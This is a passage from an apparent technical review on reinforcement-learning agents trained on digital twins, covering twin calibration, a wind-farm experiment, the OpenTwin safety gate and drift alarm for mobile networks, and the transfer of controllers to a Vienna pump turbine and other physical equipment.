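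The virtual power plant of He and colleagues restricts exploration in another way. A language model reads forecasts, prices and priorities and chooses an operating mode for each resource every 30 minutes. An optimiser turns the modes into physical actions every five minutes and enforces the constraints. While it learns, the language model can therefore try an unprofitable mode but can't directly order an action that the optimiser forbids. The optimiser enforces only the constraints in its own model, so this protection has the same weakness as a filter. Without task-specific training, none of the three language models that the team tested matched two-level reinforcement learning in the realistic simulators.

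### How far simulated evidence reaches

Outside the low-risk settings that Su and colleagues found, such as buildings, nearly all the evidence on learning agents in power systems comes from simulation. Shi and colleagues write that practical use is at an early stage and that there is a pronounced lack of studies on it. Exceptions include a prototype in the Chinese province of Jiangsu.

Failure in simulation is stronger evidence than success, because an agent that collapses a grid within days after training on an exact model of it is unlikely to do better after training on an inaccurate one. Simulation can also measure the rates of events too rare to measure in a trial on a real grid. Grid2Op provides about 250 years of synthetic data for the 36-substation grid. If a policy ran through all of it without a collapse, its collapse rate in the simulation would be below one in 83 years, with 95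 per cent confidence. The 200-step episodes in Malik's tests use almost none of this data.

Such a figure would cover only the kinds of failure the simulator can produce. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues note that Grid2Op leaves out fast changes in the seconds after a disturbance and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. *RL2Grid* and *MARL2Grid-TR* also simulate the loss of components by disconnecting them at random, whereas N-1 requires checking the loss of each one. Their agents may connect any element of a substation to either of its two busbars, which real substations don't always allow. Neither benchmark recalibrates its model with data from the agents' own actions, so the feedback between agent and twin never occurs.

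Simulating more years can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out. For example, the 2025 cascade in Spain and Portugal lasted 90 seconds, less than a third of the time covered by a single Grid2Op step.

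## Experiments on keeping a twin calibrated while an agent acts

In three recent experiments, on a simplified wind farm, stem cell culture and a mobile phone network, an agent acts, the results correct the twin, and the corrected twin guides later actions. The grid benchmarks do not close this loop. Calibration in such a loop combines corrections made at different speeds. The twin's state needs correcting with every measurement. Its parameters change more slowly, and fitting them takes more data and computing. A further correction covers discrepancy, the error that remains whatever the parameter values.

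### Correcting the state

The standard method for the state is the Kalman filter, which averages the twin's forecast and a measurement, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the twin predicts that a town will draw 100 megawatts, with an error variance of 4, and a meter with an error variance of 1 reads 104. The weight on the measurement is

K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

and the corrected estimate is 100 + 0.8 × (104 − 100) = 103.2 megawatts. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than that of either source. The filter then runs the twin forward to the next measurement and raises the variance again, to allow for changes in the meantime.

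The result depends on the variances engineers supply. If they had set the forecast's variance to 0.25, K would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 100.8, even though the meter was accurate to within about a megawatt.

A filter can also hide a faulty model. Suppose demand rises by 4 megawatts at every step, the twin always predicts no change, and K stays at 0.8. After each correction the estimate is only 1 megawatt too low, so the twin looks accurate. Its forecast for 12 steps ahead is 49 megawatts too low. An agent that trains on the twin learns from such forecasts, because a simulated future has no meter readings to correct them.

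### Fitting parameters by replay

Mendez and colleagues therefore switch the correction off when they fit parameters. Their method replays recorded episodes on the twin. For a short period before the agent takes over, the method uses measurements to move the twin's state towards that of the physical system. The twin then runs uncorrected with the recorded inputs and the agent's recorded actions. A program compares the twin's predictions with the sensor measurements and searches for parameter values that reduce the difference. It adopts those values only if they also reduce it on episodes held back from the fit.

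Engineers can fit the parameters of a power grid model with variants of the Kalman filter or with moving horizon estimation, which uses only the last N measurements. Brosinsky, Karaçelebi and Cremer (2023), in *Machine learning and digital twins*, note that moving horizon estimation can also keep the estimates within set bounds, and they apply it to a generator's inertia and damping. They report that control room software estimated a steady state from measurements and ran its studies from that snapshot, but did not yet check the model against the grid's observed dynamic response.

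### Errors that no parameter value removes

Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced the usual way of handling discrepancy in 2001. They write a measurement as

measurement = ρ × twin(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where x stands for the conditions, θ for the twin's parameters and ρ for a scale factor. The function δ is an error learned from data, usually with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt also uses.

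The difficulty is that θ and δ can explain the same data. Suppose the voltage lost along a line is its resistance times the current. The line has a resistance of 2.0 ohms, and a worn joint that the twin leaves out adds another 0.5. All measurements come from currents below 200 amperes. Each of the following twins fits them perfectly:

| Resistance in the twin (ohms) | Learned error δ below 200 A (volts) | Predicted loss at 400 A, if δ has faded to zero (volts) |
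|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 × current | 800 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 × current | 400 |

A Gaussian process centred on zero returns to zero far from its data, so the three twins disagree where an agent might explore. At 400 amperes, where the real loss is 1,000 volts, the twin with the correct resistance is off by 200 volts, while the one with the wrong resistance of 2.5 ohms happens to be right.

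Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan analysed this confusion in 2014, using a simple example to show that ignoring discrepancy gives biased and overconfident parameter estimates. Adding a learned error term corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but recovered the true parameter only when they also supplied realistic prior knowledge about the error. In the voltage example, that knowledge could come from an inspection report on the joint. Zheng and colleagues note that later studies refined the framework to deal with the confusion but did not consider how to choose a policy.

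### A wind farm with a deliberately wrong twin

Mendez and colleagues tested their method, reinforcement twinning, with a twin that could not match the physical farm under any parameter values. Both the "physical" farm and its twin are simulations of three devices in a row that take energy from a one-dimensional flow. If the front device varies its extraction at the right frequency, the flow behind it recovers faster. In the physical version, a device becomes less effective when the devices upstream of it have been running hard. This effect roughly halves the effectiveness of the two rear devices, and the twin does not include it. A policy's score is the farm's average power minus a penalty for uneven sharing among the devices.

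The loop starts with an episode on the physical system, and some episodes serve performance while others serve probing. The program replays the records, updates the twin's parameters on a schedule, and searches the twin for its best policy. To predict the score of an untried policy, it uses Kennedy and O'Hagan's form:

measured score = b₀ + b₁ × (twin's score) + δ(policy) + noise

The data determine b₁. At 1, the program takes differences between policies on the twin at face value, and at 0 it ignores them.

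The baseline policy held all three devices near their maximum and scored 39. Fifty episodes under this policy contained no information about four of the twin's six parameters, because those four affect the flow only when the front device varies its extraction. The fit gave wrong values for the other two, putting the basic recovery rate at 0.8, the highest value allowed, when the true value was 0.5. When the team gave the twin the true values of all six parameters, its prediction error was almost eight times as large, because the wrong values had compensated for the missing effect.

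The team then ran 52 probing episodes. After the first two, the program picked whichever of 16 probing policies was expected to give the most information about the least-known combination of parameters. The twin fitted to these episodes predicted the response to probing with about a fifth of the error of the twin fitted to routine data. It estimated the best frequency as 0.399, against a true value of 0.400. Probing supplied the missing data but did not add the physics missing from the twin. The recovery rate stayed at its upper bound, and a second parameter reached its own upper bound.

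Probing raised the score to 66 here because the baseline was so poor. A disturbance is less likely to improve a grid that operators have tuned for years.

The policy that scored highest on the twin scored 94 on the physical farm, before any trial-and-error search on the farm itself. The twin overestimated its score by 31 per cent. Most of the improvement on the farm came in the first seven of the 40 rounds of search. After that, scores kept rising on the twin but levelled off and then fell slightly on the farm, as one would expect when a search begins to favour policies that benefit from the twin's errors.

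### When to stop trusting the twin

From this starting point, the team compared ways of continuing the search on the physical farm, repeating each 500-episode search 50 times. The searches guided by the twin drew new policies only from a region around the policy that performed best in the twin. In one version, the region stayed the same size. In the other, its width doubled in any direction where the best policy so far lay near the edge. The searches without a twin covered the whole range of policies.

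| Search | Score after 50 episodes | Final score, region of fixed size | Final score, region that can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin updated twice | 93.7 | 96.4 | 101.6 |
| Twin never updated | 93.7 | 95.8 | 102.3 |
| Twin sets the region but predicts no scores | 93.7 | 95.8 | 100.1 |
| No twin, 128 candidates per choice | 77.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| No twin, 2,048 candidates per choice | 77.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

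The biased twin gave the guided searches a large early lead. When the region had a fixed size, however, the searches without a twin overtook them between episodes 250 and 350. The better policies load the front device less, which spares the devices behind it. The twin could not predict this benefit, and its region excluded those policies. When the region could grow, it widened toward lower loads on the front device in 49 of the 50 runs of every guided search. The guided searches then stayed ahead, and the version with updates kept its advantage even when the team counted the probing and preparation against it.

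The first update to the twin cut its median overestimate of the score from 22.5 to 4.3, but the final policies were slightly worse than those found with the old twin. Late in a search, the twin has to rank the best policies correctly, and the updates barely improved its ranking. Among the 100 best policies visited, the correlation between the twin's ranking and the measured one was −0.19 before the updates and −0.15 after them. The program also gave the updated twin more influence, with a final b₁ of 1.09 instead of 0.84. Mendez and colleagues suggest this added influence as a possible cause of the worse policies but did not isolate its effect. Engineers who judge a recalibration by average prediction error could therefore approve one that makes the next policy worse.

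The experiment's only safety limits were bounds on the commands. Expanding the region means trying policies that the twin rates poorly, and on a grid each expansion would need a safety check that doesn't rely on the same twin. Every episode started from routine operation, regardless of what the agent had done before, and the farm itself never changed. At five minutes a step, the 500 episodes of 200 steps would take almost a year.

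### Choosing every action for calibration

Zheng and colleagues, whose method seeks out uncertain actions on the physical system and penalises them on the twin, make this choice at every step instead of setting whole episodes aside. If the twin has a single unknown parameter, their measure of an action's uncertainty is roughly proportional to

(standard error of the parameter) × (effect of the parameter on the next state)

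and it also increases with the reward at stake. An action whose result doesn't depend on the parameter has no uncertainty in this sense, so it is useless for calibration and safe from the penalty. The probing criterion of Mendez and colleagues, by contrast, seeks information about all parameters, whether or not they affect the score.

The test used simulated stem cell cultures that each lasted 48 hours. Every four hours, the program decided how much of the nutrient medium to replace. The initial parameter guesses ranged from zero to four times the true values. With 20 unknown parameters, the method needed 41 per cent fewer experiments than the Gaussian-process method to reduce the relative error to 0.2, and with 30 it needed 48 per cent fewer. With 40, it did about 37 per cent better than both the Gaussian-process method and random actions.

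These gains depend on a twin with the right equations, and the wind-farm experiment deliberately used a twin without them. The cell-culture test also avoids much of the feedback between agent and twin. All the calibration data came from actions chosen to produce informative data, and the team scored each learned policy in 1,000 separate simulated cultures that were not used for calibration. In routine operation, most data would come from the learned policy itself.

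### A twin for a mobile network

Unlike the other two experiments, *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) checks each action and reports an error rate for that check. It studies the open radio access network, a type of mobile network that combines equipment from several suppliers with control programs from outside developers. One such program saves energy by switching off cells, the areas that individual transmitters serve. It has at most a second for each decision, and no single company can vouch for the result.

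Engineers usually choose a network simulator's settings by hand, but OpenTwin infers them from the network's measurements. The team ran the simulator 300 times with different settings and trained a model to predict the settings from the measurements. OpenTwin then simulates several candidate settings and keeps those that best reproduce the network. The table gives the error for some of the settings, using the better of two estimators for each.

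| Setting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Packet size | 4% |
| Bandwidth | 11% |
| Interval between reports | 11% |
| Highest speed of users | 40% |
| Lowest speed of users | 86% |
| Buffer size | 126% |

The buffer size cannot be recovered from the measurements because the traffic never came close to filling the buffer. The margin for handing a user over to a neighbouring cell also had no effect on the measurements whenever the rule that uses it was inactive. Choosing among simulated candidates reduced the mismatch with the measurements from 18.9 to 10.3 per cent, but only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good match is not evidence that the settings are correct, and they base their guarantees on prediction errors instead.

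A faster layer then corrects the simulator's output with each new report from the network. It blends two filters, one of which follows a changing scale and offset:

measurement = scale × simulated value + offset + noise

This resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula, except that the discrepancy changes over time instead of with conditions. In simulated networks of 4 to 16 cells, the correction reduced the median error from 14–35 per cent to 3–7 per cent. One update takes about a millisecond, but simulating eight seconds of a small network takes two minutes, so the program returns to the simulator's settings only when it detects drift.

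### An alarm for drift

OpenTwin checks for drift after every report, using the same betting principle as Dejavu's test of candidate policies. It measures how far the corrected twin is from the network, in standard deviations z above the usual level, and multiplies a running total E by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where δ is the size of shift it is looking for. E starts at 1, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 1/α. As in Dejavu's test, this keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, however often the program checks.

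With δ = 1 and α = 0.001, the threshold is 1,000. A normal report with z = 0 multiplies E by 0.61, and a report with z = 2 multiplies it by 4.5. If E starts at 1, five reports in a row with z = 2 set off the alarm. OpenTwin averages over several values of δ because nobody knows the size of the shift in advance.

With α set to 0.05 and no drift, the alarm went off within 5,000 reports in 2.3 per cent of simulations, compared with 51 per cent for an ordinary test repeated at every report. With α at the stricter setting of 0.001, the alarm took an average of 69 reports to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 2.5 reports to detect a shift of three standard deviations.

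The theorem on delays covers only drift that begins just after a reset. In a long quiet period E shrinks, and later evidence has to make up the loss. With δ = 1, a hundred normal reports reduce E so far that the alarm needs 38 reports with z = 2 instead of five. Averaging over smaller shifts shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. An operator could also restart the total regularly, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

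### A gate for actions

Before the control program may act, a simple model predicts the result, and OpenTwin puts a range around the prediction. The gate admits the action only if the entire range is safe. In one test, the range extended 11 per cent either side of the prediction, and the data rate had to be at least 30 megabits per second to be safe. The gate would reject an action with a predicted rate of 33, because the range reaches down to 29.4, but would admit one with a predicted rate of 34.

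The width of the range comes from past errors, by a method called adaptive conformal inference. After each decision the program compares the measured result with the range and adjusts the half-width q:

q ← max(0, q + γ × (miss − α))

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the width adjusts. For α = 0.1, a miss widens the range by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ, so the width settles where about one result in ten is a miss.

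The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose no error can exceed B. Once q reaches B there can be no more misses, so q never rises above B + γ. Each miss adds γ(1 − α) and each hit takes away at most γα, which limits the number of misses in T decisions to

αT + (B + γ)/γ

An unsafe result after an admitted action is always a miss, because the whole range was safe. The share of decisions that lead to an unsafe approval is therefore at most α plus a remainder that shrinks as T grows. This bound holds regardless of the twin's quality. With B = 50, γ = 0.5 and 10,000 decisions, the remainder is about 0.01.

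The budget counts all decisions, including those where the gate blocks the action. A budget of 0.05 allows 50 unsafe approvals in 1,000 decisions. If the gate approved only 50 actions, all of them could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. Blocked steps also affect the width of the predicted range, because the program then scores its prediction for doing nothing. If those predictions are more accurate than the ones for switching off a cell, the range will be too narrow when the agent proposes to switch one off.

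### How the gate performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the system at three levels of realism. The first used a separate run of the twin's own simulator in place of the network. In the second, the network ran complete 5G software from another source and only the radio channel was simulated, so the twin and the network shared no code. The third used real radio equipment in a laboratory, with a commercial modem and an adjustable device to weaken the signal.

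In the simulated network, an action was safe if it kept each cell's load at or below half its capacity and signal quality above a minimum. A program allowed to switch off cells freely broke these limits in 35 per cent of decisions in normal conditions and 11 per cent under drift. With the gate, the rate of unsafe approvals was at most about a tenth of the budget, for every budget from 0.05 to 0.30. In the worst drift scenario at a budget of 0.05, the rate was 0.0016.

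The theorem does not fully explain this. After drift began, results fell inside the range only 84 per cent of the time, and with bursty traffic 85 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. These runs lasted 27 to 35 decisions, in which q could rise by at most 1.75 points, although the errors required a rise of 3.5 to 9.6. Here the remainder in the bound is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for runs this short. Unsafe approvals stayed rare mainly because at least 70 per cent of the misses came at steps where the gate had refused to act anyway.

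The gate's caution reduced the energy saved. In a separate set of 210 drift runs at the loosest budget, 0.30, the gate admitted 47 per cent of the safe actions and kept 40 per cent of the saving that a controller with perfect foresight could have achieved. Of the actions it admitted, 92 per cent were safe, which is the more useful figure for an operator deciding whether to trust an approval.

The results held up reasonably well outside the simulator. Against the independent 5G software, the corrected twin's average errors were between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent in steady conditions, and there were no unsafe approvals. The ranges again contained only 85 per cent of results. On the radio equipment, the gate approved signal reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused reductions of 35 and 40. When the team carried out the refused actions, the 40-decibel reduction broke the limit and the 35-decibel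 reduction stayed just above it.

The tests with real software also uncovered a fault that no simulator had shown. In the version the team used, every control function reported success without passing the command to the part of the base station that should carry it out. A mismatch between two versions of the protocol caused the opposite problem, in which the base station carried out the command but the sender received a failure notice. Zhang and colleagues found seven such defects, five of which cannot appear when all equipment comes from one supplier. They now confirm each action by checking what the base station actually does.

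The same fault would corrupt calibration by replay. If the records list a command that never took effect, the fitting program will look for parameters under which the command does nothing. An agent trained on the resulting twin would learn that the command is harmless.

### If the agent causes the drift

Most drift in the tests came from changes the team scripted, such as a jump in traffic or a weaker signal. An agent can also cause drift by moving the network into conditions where the twin is less accurate or by changing how people use the network. The guarantees for some parts of OpenTwin hold better than those for others when the agent causes the drift.

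The gate's guarantee holds up best because it applies to any sequence of errors, including one the agent causes, as long as the errors stay below B and the program scores each action against the range used to approve it. But it covers only the result measured immediately after the action. Suppose switching off cells each evening gradually drives users to a neighbouring network's transmitters, which overload a month later. Each decision would have passed its check, and the overload would not count against any of them.

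The guarantee against false alarms assumes that, while nothing has changed, the average deviation stays at its usual level regardless of what happened before. Deviations may rise when the agent enters unfamiliar conditions, even though the network is the same. An alarm is then useful, because the twin is less accurate in those conditions. However, recalibration changes which actions pass the gate, and the new actions change the conditions, which may set off the alarm again. The bound on how long the twin stays inaccurate does not cover this cycle, because it assumes that the system starts afresh after each alarm, independently of the past.

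An alarm also cannot detect the twin's errors about conditions that no longer occur. In the earlier example of an agent that opens a line whenever demand peaks, E would stay low however wrong the twin was about that line. Similarly, the theorem about the fast correction requires the simulator's outputs to keep varying enough to determine the filter's coefficients, and an agent that holds the system steady may prevent this. Scheduled probing could restore the missing data, but OpenTwin doesn't include any.

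### What a power grid would require

The error budgets would have to be far smaller for a grid agent that makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. A budget of 0.05 would permit more than 5,000 unsafe approvals a year, and even the measured rate of 0.0016 would produce 168. Limiting them to one a decade would require a budget of about one in a million. Zhang and colleagues note that a gate calibrated on n decisions cannot certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), so calibration would need about a million decisions, which would take the agent nine and a half years to make.

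The method also needs a setting where misses are tolerable, because it widens its range in response to them. In a mobile network, a miss may mean a slow connection for a few seconds. On a grid, it could start a cascade, leaving no next decision at which to use the wider range. Operators could let the gate learn from harmless errors, such as a flow of 70 per cent of a line's limit where the twin predicted 60. The proof would still hold for the rate of those errors, but operators could infer little about the size of the rare large misses from a low rate of small ones.

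The gate needs measurements to compare with the predicted range. After an action, the operator can measure flows and voltages, but cannot measure whether the grid meets the N-1 limit, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component. A gate for N-1 would have to learn from the few real outages, or from a second model with different flaws.

On a grid, the gate would also need a tested emergency action to fall back on when it blocks an action, because doing nothing can leave an overload in place, as in Malik's outage test. In the energy-saving test, blocking an action usually leaves a cell switched on, which wastes power but serves users. The baseline policy would have to take over while engineers recalibrate the twin after an alarm.

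Confirming that an action took place is easier on a power grid than in a mobile network. When a breaker opens, the current through it should fall to zero, and engineers can verify this with a meter on the line, independently of the breaker's own signal. They should record an action for calibration only after such a check.

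## Controllers trained on a twin and tested on real machines

On a physical machine, commands arrive late, sensors misread and valves stick, even if the twin doesn't model these faults. A team at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, has moved a learned controller from a simulated model to a 400-kilowatt laboratory machine. Tests on scientific equipment, a video game and a robotic fish help explain what such a transfer depends on.

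### A pump turbine in Vienna

A pumped storage plant uses spare electricity to pump water uphill and recovers the energy later by letting the water run down through a turbine. In a reversible pump turbine, a single wheel, the runner, does both jobs. Before starting the machine as a pump, operators typically blow compressed air into it to push the water away from the runner, which reduces the torque needed to start. They bring the runner up to speed, synchronise the machine with the grid and let the water back in. *Improving Control of Energy Systems With Reinforcement Learning* (Tubeuf, aus der Schmitten and colleagues, 2024) reports that changes of operating mode currently follow fixed timings with big safety margins. Faster changes would help balance wind and solar power.

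Tubeuf, Birkelbach and colleagues (2023) propose training an agent in three steps in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Energy Systems through Transfer Learning*. The agent first learns on a basic model made from historical data, then on a detailed simulation of the machine, and finally adapts its policy on the machine itself, carrying the policy from each step to the next. By the time it reaches the machine, it should have discarded the worst actions and need only small adjustments.

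The detailed simulation assumes that flow rises in proportion to the runner's speed and pressure in proportion to the square of that speed. The team added correction factors to match measurements from the rig and took the torque curves directly from those measurements. The simulated flow was within 20 per cent of the measured flow in three operating modes (pump, pump brake and turbine) and further off in the other two. The team accepted this because its first task was starting the pump, but said the model had to represent every mode correctly before it could serve as the complete virtual part of a digital twin.

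One formula shows how simple parts of this early model were. It multiplies the measured torque by the water level in the pipe below the runner, as a fraction of the highest possible level:

torque = (x / 0.807 m) × measured torque at this speed and guide vane opening

The machine counts as blown out when the water level x is below 0.639 metres. At that level the formula still gives 79 per cent of full torque, which seems far too high for a runner that the air is supposed to have cleared of water. The error is in the formula's straight-line shape, so better parameter values would not fix it.

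The 2023 agent controlled only the air valve, while the runner stood still. It earned reward for keeping the water between 0.227 and 0.639 metres, since air can escape from the machine at lower levels. It lost points for using air and for switching the valve, and a run ended with a large penalty if it used a kilogram of air. Training took 542 simulated runs of up to two minutes each, or at most 18 hours of machine time. Half the agent's actions were random at the start. The trained policy opened the valve until the water was low, closed it, and opened it again when leaks had let the water rise to the threshold. The team acknowledged that a simple controller with two switching levels could have done the same.

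*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that penalties and ending episodes early teach an agent to avoid a limit but cannot guarantee that it will respect it at every step. As an alternative, the review describes building limits into the calculation, for example by clamping voltages to between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value. It says this gives deterministic guarantees, but like those of a safety filter, they are only as reliable as the model.

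The team then moved on to the full start-up sequence. The abstract of *Improving Control of Energy Systems With Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in simulation, the agent's control could compete with traditional approaches but took a lot of computing to find. *Reinforcement Learning in Hydropower* (Freiin von Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2025) also applies reinforcement learning to the start-up in a physics-based simulation of a pumped storage system.

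The group had also proposed off-policy learning, in which an algorithm evaluates one policy using actions chosen by another, as Dejavu does. This allows engineers to judge a policy without letting it experiment on the machine. The agent in the final study used PPO, which learns from the actions of its own current policy, and the team trained it only on the twin.

### From a neural network to readable rules

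*Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine* (Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports the rig test. After training and validating the agent on the twin, the team converted the agent's policy into a set of rules, a step called distillation, and used the rules to control the machine. In a common version of distillation, engineers run the trained policy through many simulated situations, record what it does in each, and fit a small set of if-then rules to the record. An invented example is "if the runner is above 95 per cent of full speed and the air valve is closed, open the guide vanes by 10 per cent".

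Engineers can read rules like this before a test and compare each one with the machine's limits, which they can't do with the thousands of numbers in a neural network. Fixed rules also give the same response to the same readings, with no random exploration. Tubeuf and colleagues name trust, along with training and deployment, as an obstacle to learned control in energy systems, and present the rules as a way to make the result interpretable and verifiable.

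The distilled rules only approximate the neural network's policy, so engineers need to test both the rules and the network on the twin. Fixed rules also can't adapt to the machine, and adapting to it was the third step of the 2023 plan. The rig test is evidence that a strategy found on a twin can work on a real machine, but it did not test an agent exploring on one.

On the 400-kilowatt rig, the learned strategy cut start-up time by more than 30 per cent compared with a conventional approach. The machine synchronised and reached its target flow sooner. The study also reports that model errors and delays limited the transfer from simulation to the machine. *RELY*, the project page of the Austrian research funding agency FFG, makes a weaker claim. Its final summary says that the learned strategies "reproduce and partially accelerate" conventional procedures while respecting safety constraints.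 It does not report the number of starts or how close the machine came to the safety limits.

How impressive the 30 per cent is depends on the conventional sequence it was compared with. If that sequence had the usual big safety margins, engineers might have saved some of the time by tightening its timings. Conventional control can also be very fast. *Dynamic power response shaping using adaptive constraints in feedback control* describes a 45-kilowatt pump turbine with two runners that turn in opposite directions. Ordinary feedback control delivered the full change in power needed to support grid frequency in under 3.92 seconds as a turbine and under 0.23 seconds as a pump. These times are not directly comparable with the Vienna result because starting a machine is a different task.

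### Where the safety came from

The twin made the rig test safer by keeping random actions off the machine, but this protection depended on how accurate the twin's model was. *Entwicklung und Inbetriebnahme einer Testumgebung für eine Pumpturbinenmodellmaschine* (Bernhardt, 2026), a thesis on preparing the rig for these tests, describes a pump start on the real machine, without the learning agent, that showed noticeable delays in communication and inertia in the system. Bernhardt suggests adding these measurements to the simulation.

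An example with invented rates shows why delays matter. Suppose the air pushes the water down by 5 centimetres a second, and a rule closes the valve when the level reaches 0.24 metres. On a twin without delays, the water stops there, above the critical level of 0.227 metres. If the command takes 0.4 seconds to arrive, the water falls another 2 centimetres to 0.22 metres, which is below the critical level. An engineer who didn't know about the delay would not find the problem by reading the rule.

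The readable rules therefore protect against strange or random commands, but not against an error in the twin that makes a sensible-looking rule unsafe. The rig's own protection can protect against such an error. Before the learned controller ran, Bernhardt assessed the risks, changed components, added safety measures to the control system and tested the identified hazards by experiment. These measures work even if the twin is wrong, as long as they use direct measurements and their own limits.

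Their role makes it hard to credit the twin with the safe outcome. To separate the contributions, engineers would need to know how often the protection intervened and how the neural network would have behaved on the rig without being turned into rules. They would also need to report violations in the same terms as the limits, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends. For the air valve, they could report the lowest water level during each start alongside the limit of 0.227 metres.

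### Accelerators, a tokamak and laboratory robots

Particle accelerators suit such tests because operators must tune them repeatedly under hard safety limits. Engineers at Fermilab trained an agent to regulate the power supply for an accelerator's magnets. *Developing Robust Digital Twins and Reinforcement Learning for Accelerator Control Systems* (2021) reports that the agent did two to four times better than the usual controller. But the engineers trained and tested it only on the twin, leaving the live system for future work.

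Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, calls accelerator control the field's most mature use of reinforcement learning, with policies already deployed on real machines. A doctoral thesis by Kaiser (2026) develops methods for moving policies from simulation to accelerators, using tuning tasks at two facilities, ARES and LCLS. Anzalone finds that reinforcement learning has an advantage when a task recurs often and a fast simulator exists, because one training run then serves many uses. It also suits control loops too fast for methods that must search for a new answer each time. Elsewhere, older optimisation methods remain competitive. Starting a pump turbine fits the first case well. Responding to a rare combination of grid failures does not fit because the task seldom recurs, although a grid agent could still learn from simulated failures.

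The best-known earlier case is a controller for a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma in fusion experiments. Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, published it in 2022 for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller read measurements of the magnetic field and set the voltages of the coils that shape the plasma. After training in a simulator, it ran on the tokamak, where it managed complex tasks and responded well to situations it had not met before. This was strong evidence that a simulator can prepare a policy for a fast and complicated physical process. Zhou and colleagues note that only institutions with access to the device can take the work further, which also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat.

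The Vienna team replaced learning on the machine itself with fixed rules, but in *TwinBridge* (2026), policies trained on twins continue to learn on real laboratory robots, in tasks such as loading a tube into a centrifuge. A human operator can replace any action the policy chooses. The training records store the action the robot carried out and note the intervention, so that the agent does not attribute the result of the replacement to the action it proposed. An operator has time to step in when a robot is moving a pipette, but not during a cascading failure on a power grid, where the replacement would have to be automatic.

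### A gap of 11.6

Zhou and colleagues built a platform for less than $400, not counting the computers, to measure how much performance an agent loses when it moves from a simulation to physical equipment. The agent plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the simulation, the agent receives the game's image directly, and the game waits for each move. The first physical version replaces the direct image with a camera pointed at the screen, but the game still waits. In the second, the game runs on a separate computer without waiting, and the agent sends its moves through an electronic keyboard. Each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames of the game.

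The score compares an agent with random play and with an average human player:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play therefore scores 0 and an average human scores 1. The team trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps and tested each agent over 100 games. The table shows averages of the middle half of the results.

| Trained in | Tested in | Score | Training time (days) |
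|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.61 | 0.3 |
| Simulation | Camera version | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Simulation | Full physical version | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Camera version | Camera version | 0.65 | 8.2 |
| Full physical version | Full physical version | 0.49 | 19.1 |

The gap of 11.6 is the simulation-trained agent's score in simulation (11.61) minus its score in the full physical version (0.02). Zhou and colleagues also describe it as a 1,160 per cent loss, which can be confusing because the percentage is relative to human performance. The agent lost 99.8 per cent of its own score in simulation.

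The figure also reflects how well the agent did in simulation more than how badly it failed on the physical system. An agent that scored 1 in simulation and 0 on the physical system would have a gap of only 1, yet it would have failed just as completely. Engineers comparing controllers for a power grid would do better to report both scores, along with violations of the limits.

The experiment is most useful for finding the cause of the failure. The rules of the game were the same in every version, so the simulator had no errors in how the ball or paddle moved. The agent failed as soon as the camera replaced the direct image, even though the game still waited for its moves, so delays cannot explain the failure. The camera image was slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly affect a human player. Training with the camera did not make the agents robust either. When the team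 shifted the cropped image up by five pixels, the scores of the two agents trained on the physical versions fell from 0.65 and 0.49 to 0.02.

A grid agent could face a similar change even if the grid stayed the same. Suppose it receives each line's loading as a share of the line's limit, and engineers correct one line's limit in the database from 400 to 500 megawatts. A flow of 400 megawatts on that line would then appear as 0.8 instead of 1.0. Even a twin that models the flows perfectly would not prepare the agent for this unless the agent's training included such changes.

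The result comes from one game, one standard algorithm and one trained agent per version. The team did not use domain randomisation, which might have made the agent less sensitive to the camera. Agents in other experiments have transferred far better. Those trained with SPiDR, for example, stayed within their limits on a real car and a real four-legged robot. The 11.6 therefore measures how badly transfer can go without precautions.

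Delays could matter much more on a grid than they did in the game. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that doesn't know how long breakers take to open and close. If it operates several in quick succession, it could cause a short circuit.

### A robotic fish and the limits of its simulator

Engineers can restrict the agent to actions that the simulator simulates well, instead of making the simulator more accurate. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) did this with a soft robotic fish. A single motor bends its tail, and an overhead camera tracks its position. The team trained the controller in a fast simulator that calculates the force of the water only from the fish's current motion and leaves out the swirling wake.

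This simplification creates an opening for the agent. In the simulator, thrust depends on the speed of the tail:

tail speed = amplitude × 2π × frequency, and thrust ∝ (tail speed)²

In the simulator, a 30-degree stroke at 1.3 beats a second gives the same thrust as a 5-degree stroke at 7.8 beats a second. A real fish relies on wide, slow strokes and the wake they produce. When the policy could command the motor directly, it learned to use small, fast strokes, and the team had no measurements of such strokes to check the simulator against.

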